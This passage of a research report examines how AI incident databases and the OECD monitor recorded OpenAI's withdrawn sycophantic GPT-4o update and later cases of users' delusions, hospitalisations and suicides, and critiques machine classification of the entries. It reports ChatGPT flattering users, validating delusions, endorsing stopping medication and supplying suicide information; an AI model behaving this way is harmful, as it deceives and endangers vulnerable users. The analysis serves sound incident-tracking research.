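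The update is also missing from the entries printed in full on the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT* page (late 2026) and *OpenAI* page (12 August 2026). This is weaker evidence, because each page prints only four entries per role in full, a small sample of the many under each name.

Even the GPT-4o page is incomplete. It omits the entry on fake receipts, although that entry's title names the model. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to label the systems involved in new incidents, but they do not require anyone to research missing labels whenever an older entry needs a change. So an entry from 2025 could easily lack the GPT-4o label.

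By their standard, an editor should search the full incident list, the relevant company and product pages, likely alternative names and, if possible, an export of the whole database before declaring something absent. By that measure, the roundup and the product pages make a separate entry for the update unlikely but do not rule it out.

A search of numbered entries could miss submissions still under review, which the AI Incident Database keeps in a separate view listed under *Apps and Summaries*. It could also miss reports that the editors accepted but did not consider incidents.

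### What the database counts as an incident

In 2022 the AI Incident Database had a growing backlog of reports that did not meet its criteria. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, traced this to the definition of an incident, "An alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". They called the definition "eventy" because a risk has to result in harm before it counts. One example was research showing that small changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system, a weakness nobody had exploited.

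McGregor and colleagues introduced the category "issue" for an "alleged harm by an AI system that has yet to occur or be detected". Readers can search issues together with incidents. In most cases, they added, the choice between the two categories depends on whether somebody alleges that the event meets the stricter definition of an incident. An editor reading coverage of the GPT-4o update therefore has to consider what people claimed as well as what the model did.

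The 2026 guide keeps this distinction and specifies that the harm must be to "people, property, or the environment". The guide is only an approximate test for a decision made in spring 2025, because the AI Incident Database describes its rules for accepting or rejecting reports as growing. Still, the guide's five questions are the most detailed public statement of what the editors look for.

| Question in the guide | The withdrawn update | Answer |
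|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began the rollback on 28 April | Yes, though the tendency may have begun earlier |
| Is an AI system identifiable? | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, as OpenAI confirmed | Yes |
| Did the system help cause the harm? | The model wrote the replies, but nobody traced an injury to them at the time | Only if there was a harm |
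| Is there harm or credible near harm? | Replies to testers, slight or secondhand complaints, and risks that OpenAI acknowledged | Doubtful |
| Is the evidence adequate? | Two posts by OpenAI and wide press coverage | Yes, for the behaviour |

Editors could easily have dated the update to 25 April. They prefer the day of the event, then the day harm first occurred, and use a publication date only as a last resort. Evidence was also plentiful, and the guide ranks company disclosures among the highest sources of evidence.

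Under the guide's rule for chatbots, a false or offensive reply alone is not enough for an incident. Editors should also look for something more, such as a user who relied on the reply, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or a credible chain of events leading towards harm. An incorrect answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error.

Most of the alarming replies from April, including the one about stopping medication, fail this test because testers had prompted them. Another case, reported by *Bloomberg*, looks similar. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote some. Nobody who actually had an eating disorder came forward in the coverage.

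The reports from people who were using ChatGPT for real purposes come closer to qualifying as incidents. If the Reddit user had reported that the friend's relationship ended on the chatbot's advice, an editor could have recorded reliance and a consequence, although the only evidence would have been one anonymous post. The woman who had trouble trusting the chatbot suffered little more than annoyance, which the guide explicitly excludes.

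Near harm offers a better argument for an entry. The guide counts an event as near harm if the system set off a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something external stopped it. In its example, a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, there is usually no near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update after users complained, which is closer to the worker cutting the power than to the robot shutting itself down.

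But the guide's examples each involve a specific person in danger. Someone is standing near the robot, and in the other example a bank employee stops a particular customer from sending money to a scammer. Editors must be able to document both the chain of events and the intervention. In April 2025 nobody had identified a user who was about to act on a sycophantic reply when the rollback happened. ChatGPT's size makes it likely that there were some, but the guide does not accept scale as a substitute for harm. It notes that service outages can affect thousands of people without qualifying.

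The wording of the coverage also fit an issue better than an incident. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that such behaviour "can raise safety concerns". VentureBeat (2025) wrote that the model had supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", and Georgetown Law later described it as endorsing harmful statements. All three described bad replies or possible consequences, but none alleged harm to a particular person. By 1 May Fortune (2025) was treating sycophancy as an industry-wide problem, and the guide does not count general trends as events.

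The guide's definition of an issue covers harm that has yet to "be detected" as well as harm that has yet to occur. This fits what was known at the beginning of May quite well, so under the guide's definitions the withdrawn update was most naturally an issue.

### Chatbot faults that did get entries

The editors have not always applied such a strict test. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users in February 2023 and for Bing's failure to find film showtimes because it had the date wrong. It also has entries for how easily people bypassed ChatGPT's content filters in late 2022, and for a fault in November 2024 that stopped ChatGPT from responding properly to prompts with certain people's names. None of these involved an obvious injury, and the showtimes case looks like the kind of ordinary friction that the 2026 guide excludes.

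A March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database's About page describes the database's first 1,000 or more reports as "intentionally broad in nature". Part of the explanation may be that the guide's threshold reflects a stricter practice that developed later.

Yet the spring 2025 roundup also includes events with no clear victim in the title, such as the darknet launch of Xanthorox AI, a cyberattack platform, and the circulation for the second year running of AI-generated pictures of the singer Katy Perry at the Met Gala. There is also an entry for the odd replies that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave in May 2025.

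A later entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1253*, is closer still to the withdrawal. It does not depend on one identifiable victim, because it is based on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. However, that estimate described people already in distress, whereas in May OpenAI had described only what the flattering model might lead to.

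An editor who wanted to open an entry for the update would therefore have had precedents. The guide also offers a possible basis, since it covers psychological harm and lets editors list an interest such as "epistemic integrity" (roughly, people's ability to know and reason from reliable information) as harmed. The definition made an entry harder to justify, but the guide's rules are defaults and editors may depart from them.

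### What can be said about AIAAIC

Searches found no AIAAIC entry for the withdrawal, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Web searches returned no pages from AIAAIC's own site. A copy of the front sheet of its public spreadsheet dates from July 2024, nine months before the update. That sheet has links for submitting incidents and reading classifications and definitions, but no entries.

On this sheet, AIAAIC describes its repository as covering "incidents and controversies driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (January 2025) describes it in similar terms. These descriptions give only the repository's scope; the criteria are in AIAAIC's user guide.

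The April episode was a controversy in the ordinary sense, so if AIAAIC really has no entry for it, its scope is probably not the reason.

AIAAIC's submission form gives some idea of what an entry could contain. Most of its questions would be easy to answer for the update, but the one about effects would be as hard as it is for the AI Incident Database. The form has no separate question about the cause, so anyone who wanted to include OpenAI's account of its reward signals would have to put it in the description of what happened.

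The possible explanations for a missing entry can be tested properly only against the AI Incident Database, because AIAAIC's entries and criteria were not available.

### Why the update has no entry of its own

Perhaps nobody submitted it. MIT warns users of its tracker that the underlying database relies on submissions. Some governments have begun to require incident reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a paper by the database's staff, cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to report "serious" incidents to national authorities, and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Neither law requires anyone to report a sycophantic chatbot to the AI Incident Database.

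In the roundup, Atherton attributes the late arrival of many older cases partly to "resource limitations" and partly to the time it takes to recognise something as a distinct, documentable event. He asks readers to send in reports, and writes that the database can only record what enters public view. Atherton and McGregor list further constraints, including language, press freedom, companies' willingness to disclose and the number of editors available. They warn that a lack of records for a sector or country does not show that it has no incidents.

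Most of these constraints should have made the GPT-4o update more likely to be recorded. By their account, the database probably overrepresents prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and the rollback involved all three. It also didn't need an outside submitter, since Atherton opens so many of the new entries himself. He or a colleague very probably saw the news. A shortage of time is a more plausible explanation than ignorance, because an editor with a backlog of clear cases might well put off a doubtful one.

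Another possibility is that the editors absorbed the update into later entries. The best evidence for this is the AI Incident Database's *Report 6693*, a copy of the *New York Times* investigation that identified the withdrawn version as HH. The investigation is the fullest outside account of the update, but the editors attached it to entries for two other events, both involving harm to users, including the entry based on OpenAI's estimates.

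Incident 1106 in the AI Incident Database, about chatbots allegedly reinforcing users' delusions, also covers the period of the update, drawing on reports from March to June 2025. Its description mentions chatbots telling users to stop taking their medication, but does not mention the update.

The timing suggests that absorption was not the original reason for the missing entry. The editors had reached number 1090 by the end of May, and all three entries have higher numbers, so in the first weeks after the rollback the editors had no entry to absorb the update into. The current guide also allows a broad entry for a bounded episode alongside separate entries for particular cases within it. Absorption may explain why nobody opened an entry later, when people were publicly debating the update's connection to harmed users.

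The event was probably left out mainly because it did not clearly meet the definition, though lack of time may have contributed. This explanation fits the timing, the guide's rule on chatbots and the cautious wording of the coverage. It also explains why the editors handled six other events from the same week but left out one of the most widely reported. The conclusion remains tentative because editors applied the rules more loosely to the older entries on Bing and the pictures of Katy Perry, and the same approach would have let the update in.

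Two records could change this assessment. An issue report on the rollback, filed in May 2025, would make it nearly certain that the editors considered the event and found no harm in it. A submission still waiting for review would suggest instead that the entry is missing because of their workload.

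## Entries on users' delusions and deaths linked to GPT-4o

The AI Incident Database has entries about people who allegedly came to harm while talking to ChatGPT in 2025, and five of them are close in subject to the withdrawn update. Two of the five cover groups of users. Entry 1106 is about delusions that chatbots allegedly reinforced, and entry 1253 is about OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis.

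The other three entries, all in the AI Incident Database, each concern one person. *Incident 1151* is about Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin who went into hospital with mania after ChatGPT endorsed his theory of faster-than-light travel. *Incident 1192* (2025) is about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide after months of conversations with GPT-4o. *Incident 1569* (2026) is about Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt.

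| Entry | Date | Harmed parties | MIT subdomain | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1106 | 13 June 2025 | Eugene Torres, Alexander Taylor, "Andrew", "Allyson"; users of ChatGPT, Copilot and OpenAI | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| 1151 | 26 May 2025 | Jacob Irwin and his family; ChatGPT users | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| 1192 | 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine and his family; minors; six groups of users and vulnerable people | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
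| 1253 | 27 October 2025 | Six groups of users and vulnerable people, nobody by name | 5.1 | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| 1569 | 28 March 2025 | Michael Lines; people with bipolar disorder; six groups of users and vulnerable people | No code | No code | No code | No code |

The four coded entries have identical codes, and the database labels all of them "Machine-Classified". Subdomain 5.1 is "Overreliance and unsafe use".

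Entry 1569 had no codes in a copy dated 4 September 2026, two months after the editors opened the entry, possibly only because nobody had run the classifier on it yet. An earlier English copy of entry 1151 also has no codes, but a machine-translated Japanese copy from 4 September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1151*, has all four.

The AI Incident Database gives the same codes to a later death in *Incident 1387*, that of Austin Gordon, a Colorado man who died in November 2025. His mother's lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o romanticised suicide over months of intimate conversations. According to the headline of the linked report, it also blames OpenAI for bringing GPT-4o back, presumably after GPT-5 had replaced it. Bringing the model back was a very different decision from the one OpenAI made in April, but a reader who filtered the database by its codes could not tell the two apart.

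### The dates against the update

OpenAI started rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and had removed it by 29 April. Lines overdosed on 28 March and Raine died on 11 April, so neither case can be attributed to the update.

Lines's complaint, filed on 1 July 2026, alleges that he told GPT-4o about his bipolar disorder and his medication. It says the chatbot then spent weeks validating his belief that he was Jesus, took on a divine persona, and failed to redirect him when he expressed suicidal intent. These are one side's allegations, and the entry includes no response from OpenAI. The OECD's monitor has its own entry on the case, *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026). If the complaint is accurate, GPT-4o was reinforcing a user's delusions a month before the update. GG, the sycophantic version that OpenAI later restored, dates only from late March,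 so Lines must have had many of these conversations with an older version.

Raine's conversations spanned several versions. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025), which draws on the parents' complaint, reports that he first told the chatbot about feeling numb at the end of November 2024. In January, it gave him information about suicide methods. It repeatedly urged him to tell someone how he felt, but at the end of March it also discouraged him from leaving a sign his family might have noticed. GG would have been the default by then or soon after, so it could have played a part in the last two weeks of his life, but it cannot explain the chatbot's responses in January.

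The *Times* investigation of November 2025, filed under the same entry, reports instead that Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. A March start would fit much better with the view that the spring updates had changed the chatbot. The editor's note on the entry gives January, as the complaint does. It also gives the dates of the earlier attempts, the death and the lawsuit, but does not mention which version of GPT-4o was running at any point.

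It is also unclear how much of what happened to Raine was sycophancy. Giving out dangerous information is a different failure from flattering someone, though the same tendency to please users might produce both. His father told the *Times* that ChatGPT supported and justified every thought his son had, which sounds like sycophancy.

The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) is the only report under entry 1151, which covers Irwin's case. Its reporter reviewed Irwin's conversations from 1 May onwards. Irwin had started discussing his propulsion system with ChatGPT in March. By May, it was telling him that he had "rewrote physics", and when he asked whether he was unwell, it replied, "No. Not by any clinical standard." He was hospitalised on 26 May with severe mania and psychotic symptoms, left, and then returned for 17 days. The *Journal*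 mentions the April rollback and notes that the troubling conversations took place afterwards, in May.

According to employees who spoke to the *Times*, the default model in May was GG again. If so, a user harmed by GPT-4o's sycophancy that month was talking to the version OpenAI had chosen as the remedy. Neither the *Journal* nor the entry identifies the version Irwin used.

Entry 1106 is harder to date because it covers several people. Its listed date, 13 June 2025, is probably when a news report came out, since nothing in the description happened that day. One of the people, a Manhattan accountant named Eugene Torres, allegedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and cut himself off from others. In May he began discussing the idea that reality is a simulation, according to *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), The Star's reprint of a *Times*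 report. May is also too late for the update.

Police killed Alexander Taylor in April, after he had reportedly asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. The entry doesn't give the day, so his is the only named case in the five entries that could, by its date, have overlapped with the update. Even if it did, the update was live for less than a week, and he had evidently come to believe in the entity before he asked for it back, so his belief may have begun before the update.

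Entry 1253 draws on estimates OpenAI made after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. The company analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people. Another 0.15 per cent, which would be 1.2 million people out of the same total, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures describe people using ChatGPT after GPT-4o was no longer the default model, and they do not establish that the chatbot caused anyone's condition.

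Some people connect the wave of cases with the update itself. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, treats 25 April as a turning point. He had suggested in a 2023 article that chatbots might feed delusions. Since April, users and their families have sent him many emails, and monthly visits to the article have risen from about 100 to more than 1,300.

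Visits to an article mostly measure public attention, which press coverage was also driving that spring. The updated model was live for five days, so it is unlikely to have caused conversations that went on through May and June, unless it started beliefs that its successor then reinforced. Østergaard calls the link a hypothesis and wants researchers to test it. The dates in the database fit better with a longer period of sycophantic behaviour that began before the update and continued after its removal. They cannot confirm this, because the five entries were chosen by press attention and are not a representative sample, and a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without any recent change in its training.

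### What the reports contain and the codes omit

The gap between codes and reports is clearest for the *Times* investigation, the main outside account of the update. The editors filed it under entries 1192 and 1253. The article opens by describing a company that "turns a dial" on its product and unintentionally destabilises some users' minds.

It also describes decisions unrelated to the update. OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. In March 2025, its researchers and a team at MIT published a study in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but the company did not act on the idea for months. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some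 harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

People made these decisions, some of them before the conversations in question. Both entries nevertheless list the cause as AI, the intent as unintentional and the timing as post-deployment, and both are in a subdomain about users who rely on a system too much. Neither description mentions sycophancy. Neither entry includes the date its codes were assigned, so the classifier may have run on 1192 before the investigation appeared. Entry 1253 dates from only a few weeks before the investigation.

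The lawsuit also makes entry 1192 harder to classify. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which defines the fields at greater length than the entries do, a risk counts as human-caused when it comes from actions such as malicious design, poor choice of training data or improper use of a system. The parents' complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency.

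Their amended complaint also covers earlier training guidance. It alleges that OpenAI changed its Model Spec in May 2024 and February 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Loosened Suicide-Talk Rules Before Teen's Death, Lawsuit Alleges* (2025). The changes allegedly moved suicide from the topics that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss to "risky situations" that call for care. The new rules still told the model to refuse suicide advice, but according to the complaint, they also told it never to "change or quit the conversation".

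OpenAI told the *Times* in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, "where parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A member of its safety team said experts had advised the company to keep talking to people in distress, because this may support them better than giving a hotline number and then going silent. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that newer safeguards included breaks in long sessions and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. In November 2025, OpenAI argued in court that Raine had misused ChatGPT, according to Japanese newspaper reports collected in the OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025).

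In court, the parents blame design choices and OpenAI blames improper use. Both accounts blame people, so under the longer definition either would make the entity human. The entry instead codes it as AI, which best matches OpenAI's statement outside court that a trained safeguard weakened during long conversations. A coder could defend that choice, since an untested complaint is weak evidence about design. But the entry does not show that anyone weighed the accounts, and a single value cannot show that the cause is disputed. The description does this better by recording the parents' allegation that "design choices nurtured dependency and failed safeguards".

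The description and codes for entry 1106 omit the rollback, sycophancy and the possible role of ChatGPT's memory feature, although one of the entry's four reports covers all three. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) mentions that OpenAI had recently rolled back an update for being "overly flattering or agreeable". It quotes Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed some of the conversations and found the chatbot "incredibly sycophantic". She also thought the memory feature reinforced delusions over time. OpenAI told Futurism that it had built in safeguards to reduce the chance of ChatGPT reinforcing harmful ideas, and was still working on sensitive situations.

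The entry's title has also become less specific. In July 2025, the database's copy of The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) listed the entry under a title that began "ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking". The title now begins "Chatbots", probably because a later report involved Microsoft's Copilot. The broader title is fair to the evidence, but Futurism had found that virtually everyone it heard about was hooked on ChatGPT in particular, which might have led a reader to ask what OpenAI had changed.

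The only statement in entry 1151 about what went wrong comes from ChatGPT. Irwin's mother typed "please self-report what went wrong" without mentioning her son's condition, and ChatGPT produced a paragraph saying it had failed to interrupt a possible manic episode. The entry describes this as an acknowledgement, qualified by the word "reportedly".

The model's confession, which made the headline, is poor evidence of a cause. A language model has no access to a record of its own training, and the question presupposed that something had gone wrong. A model that tends to agree with its user would very likely produce a confession whether or not it was true. The transcript, which the *Journal* quotes at length, is much better evidence.

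OpenAI's spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company was working to reduce ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify" negative behaviour, and a safety researcher at OpenAI called such conversations rare. Irwin has since sued. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports the claims that ChatGPT gave him "endless affirmations" and that he spent more than 60 days in hospital. The entry contains neither allegation, and its only report predates the lawsuit.

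The five entries look much alike when scored on the six facts that a full record of the update would contain. The table marks a fact as present even if the entry or report has only part of it.

| Entry | Facts in the title, description, notes and codes | Further facts in the linked reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1106 | Behaviour, harm | Withdrawal |
| 1151 | Behaviour, harm | Withdrawal |
| 1192 | Behaviour, harm | Reward change, missing test, launch decision, withdrawal |
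| 1253 | Harm | Behaviour, reward change, missing test, launch decision, withdrawal |
| 1569 | Behaviour, harm | Alleged lack of safeguards, which is outside the six |

The scores for behaviour are generous because the descriptions report what ChatGPT said to particular people but don't compare versions of the model, as the first fact requires. The harm is to particular users and in most cases has no demonstrated connection with the update. None of the five entries mentions the reward change, the missing test or the launch decision in its own text. Readers of 1192 or 1253 can find these details only by opening one particular article among the several listed.

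This is partly by design, because the database is an index to reports and keeps its own descriptions short. Someone who reads every linked article about Raine will learn a great deal, but someone who uses the codes as intended, to search or count entries, will miss much of that detail.

### How the machine classification works

Simon Mylius built the classifier as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes it as a proof of concept. The tool sends each incident to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, in two separate requests.

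In the first stage, the model reads the raw reports, summarises the incident and identifies the harms, then assigns the MIT domain, subdomain and causal codes. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm using only structured information about the harms. Mylius withheld the original reports at this stage because their commentary had led to misclassifications.

That precaution applies only to severity. The causal codes come from the first request, where the model's input includes the journalists' commentary and, for Raine, would also have included the lawyers' quotations. A coder needs that material to identify what the sources present as the cause, but including it means the code can depend on which articles the editors had attached when the classifier ran.

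The tool stores a short justification for each decision, and the MIT tracker displays a summary of the model's reasoning. The AI Incident Database shows the codes without the reasoning, so someone who reads "Entity: AI" on its entry 1192 cannot tell whether the model's reasoning addressed the design allegations and rejected them or left them out.

The taxonomy page gives totals for 988 coded entries from across the database, which suggest how the classifier tends to decide.

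| Field | Most common value | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71 per cent |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57 per cent |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97 per cent |

The GPT-4o entries are coded "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", the most common value in every field. A coder who gave all 988 entries these values without reading them would match the existing codes about 75 per cent of the time. The classifier may have coded the GPT-4o reports correctly, but the codes are so typical that they add little information about those reports. Only 22 entries are coded pre-deployment, although faults that a model acquires in training begin before deployment.

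The subdomain totals are more lopsided. Of the 261 entries in the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations, 253 have code 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. The other four subdomains have eight entries in total, so the classifier hardly ever uses 7.1, the code for misaligned goals.

### The published checks

Mylius reported from early spot checks that roughly 20 per cent of the tool's severity ratings differed by one or two points from the rating a human would give. That figure does not cover the causal codes or the subdomains. He advised readers to treat any trends in the data as illustrative. A May 2026 copy of the tracker's page, MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, still carried a warning that nobody had completed a systematic validation study.

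MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well language models classify incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the classifier, and then agreed on a final set of labels. The researchers compared eight language models with those labels, including Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using. The standard to meet was the rate at which the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

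All eight models comfortably beat that standard on the causal fields. On subdomains, the weaker ones fell short by about 10 percentage points, or one incident out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did best overall. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94 per cent of the time on average and Haiku 4.5 69 per cent.

The result gives some reason to trust how the classifier codes news reports, but much less reason to trust the codes on the GPT-4o entries, because of three features of the test's design.

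The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. All the coded GPT-4o entries are in the human-computer interaction domain, which is not among those three, so the sample had only one incident from that domain. The classifier's published accuracy on cases like Raine's therefore depends on that one incident.

Agreement on the causal fields was also measured as a simple percentage of matching answers, with no correction for chance. When nearly every incident is post-deployment, two coders will agree on timing almost automatically, so high agreement does not show that either could recognise a cause that arose in training.

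Finally, the reviewers were told to use only the raw reports, which was appropriate because the models had nothing else either. The study therefore tested whether a model and a person read the same articles in the same way, and both would make the same mistake if the articles left out the cause. Entry 1151 has one newspaper article and a chatbot's confession, so a model and a reviewer could agree on it completely and both be wrong.

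The MIT team calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one that would reclassify every report in the database with a newer model and revised instructions. The codes on these entries may therefore change, and 1569, which has none, may receive one. The team is also considering letting the classifying model score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. An entry like 1192 could then show both a user's dependence on the chatbot and a fault in the chatbot's model.

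## The OECD monitor's machine-written entries

In the AI Incident Database, a language model only adds codes to entries that editors have opened. In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, language models also select the events and write the entries. They justify each label in a few sentences, which the site prints under the question "Why's our monitor labelling this an incident or hazard?" Because this rationale is free text, it can include causes that the monitor's fixed categories don't cover.

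### How a news story becomes an entry

The monitor uses definitions that the OECD published in May 2024. An incident is an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of these harms:

- (a) "injury or harm to the health" of one or more people;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of laws on labour, intellectual property and fundamental rights;
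- (d) "harm to property, communities or the environment".

A hazard is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

Training is part of development, so a disposition that a model learned in training can cause an incident or a hazard. A hazard also does not require a victim, and the lack of one would have been the main obstacle to recording the withdrawn update in the AI Incident Database.

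The OECD describes the process on its methodology page, in a copy dated 2 December 2026:

1. Event Registry supplies groups of articles that it has tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 groups a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small model, discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Both work from Event Registry's summary of the group.
3. The same models label each article from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard. If no article comes out as either, the event drops out as unrelated.
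4. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the software picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether to merge the new event with any of them.

The page gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another. By either figure, the monitor leaves out at least 97 per cent of the AI events it examines, so even a widely reported story may not get an entry.

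The rationales in the live entries often use a label that the methodology page does not mention, "complementary information", for articles that add context or report a response without describing a new harm or risk. The OECD has evidently changed its instructions to the models without updating the page, and it may have changed the models too.

The rationale at the top of an entry is also not necessarily an overall judgement. In the three entries examined here that print a rationale for every article, the top one is a word-for-word copy of one article's rationale. The cause a reader sees first therefore depends on which article the software used.

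### The search for an entry on the update

On 4 December 2026, six searches of a web index for the withdrawn update found no OECD entry dated from 26 April to 10 May 2025. The searches did not cover the monitor's own search page, so they could have missed an entry with an unhelpful title.

A lack of news coverage cannot be the reason. Al Arabiya's *OpenAI reverses update that made ChatGPT give disingenuous responses* (2025) appeared on 30 April, and Goldman's article followed on 1 May. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, so both fall within that period if the event was the rollback.

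The OECD's method before November 2024 would probably have suited the update better. The older definition, given in the OECD's *Event Registry data*, covered unexpected events involving AI that resulted in harm, potential harm or "deviations from expected performance", wording that the current definitions lack. A model that suddenly flatters everybody deviates from expected performance even if nobody is harmed.

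The nearest entry the searches found, OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), is dated 20 May, three weeks after the rollback. It draws on Reddit posts and a *Rolling Stone* feature about heavy users who believed that ChatGPT was divine or had awakened them as prophets. The monitor labelled it an incident with psychological harm and attributed the harm to ChatGPT's outputs. Neither the summary nor the rationale mentions the update.

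### A model fault with no victim

The monitor created an entry for a different fault in OpenAI's models a week before the update. The OECD's *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks*, dated 18 April 2025, concerns o3 and o4-mini, two newly released reasoning models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The entry gives hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini, significantly higher than for earlier models.

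The monitor labelled the event a hazard, and the entry's summary and main rationale mention nobody who was harmed. According to the rationale, the hallucinations were a malfunction that could plausibly lead to harm but had not yet done so. The entry still lists economic, reputational, psychological and public-interest harm in its harm types field, so on a hazard entry this field must describe harm that might happen.

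The monitor classified the entry as a hazard by a narrow margin. Six of the entry's 64 articles are about a different subject, the models' ability to work out where a photograph was taken.

| Label | All articles | Without the six on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 24 | 22 |
| Complementary information | 21 | 21 |
| Incident | 19 | 15 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the articles. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, mentioned lawyers who had filed documents citing invented cases, and the software labelled its article an incident. But much of the disagreement appears to be noise. Four articles from the South Korean newspaper *Maeil Business* covered the same finding over two days, and the software labelled three of them hazards and one an incident. Two Chinese sites ran a story under almost the same headline. Both rationales mention that reinforcement learning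 had over-optimised the models, yet one article is labelled an incident and the other a hazard.

The software took the entry's main rationale from a South Korean article that treats the hallucinations as a malfunction, and that rationale does not mention reinforcement learning. A training explanation appears only much further down the entry.

These labels suggest why the GPT-4o update might have dropped out. The software labelled an article in the Brazilian newspaper *O Globo* complementary information because it "focuses on the recognition of the problem and efforts to mitigate it". Most early stories about the GPT-4o update had the same focus. Al Arabiya's headline and Goldman's both begin with OpenAI reversing the update, and OpenAI's first post was an apology with promises. If the software labelled every such article complementary information, the event would have become "unrelated" and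 disappeared.

The hallucination stories had no fix to report, so they focused on the fault itself. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update made an entry for the rollback less likely. This is a guess, because the OECD does not publish the events it rejects. The models may also have merged the rollback with another ChatGPT story, as they merged the photograph stories with the hallucination stories.

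### Sycophancy as a cause in later entries

In August 2025 the monitor recorded a case much like Jacob Irwin's. *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* concerns Allan Brooks, a Toronto man with no history of mental illness who spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT, which repeatedly affirmed his belief that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The monitor classified all seven articles as incidents and listed the harm type as psychological.

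The seven rationales agree much less about the cause. The main one, from *The Indian Express*, refers to the system's "use and malfunction" but describes the malfunction in terms of its outputs, as inaccurate, overly flattering and uncorrected responses. For Futurism's article, the model wrote "malfunction or design", with sycophancy as an example. The rationale for *India Today* goes furthest. In it, the model wrote that ChatGPT "did not malfunction per se" and that its "design and training led to sycophantic behavior".

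The *India Today* version comes closest to describing a learned disposition. A model that flatters because training rewarded flattery is behaving as its training shaped it to, so "malfunction" is a poor word, although OpenAI did not intend the result. The definitions cover such cases by including the word "development". The entry doesn't indicate which of the seven versions to prefer, and the software put one of the less informative ones at the top.

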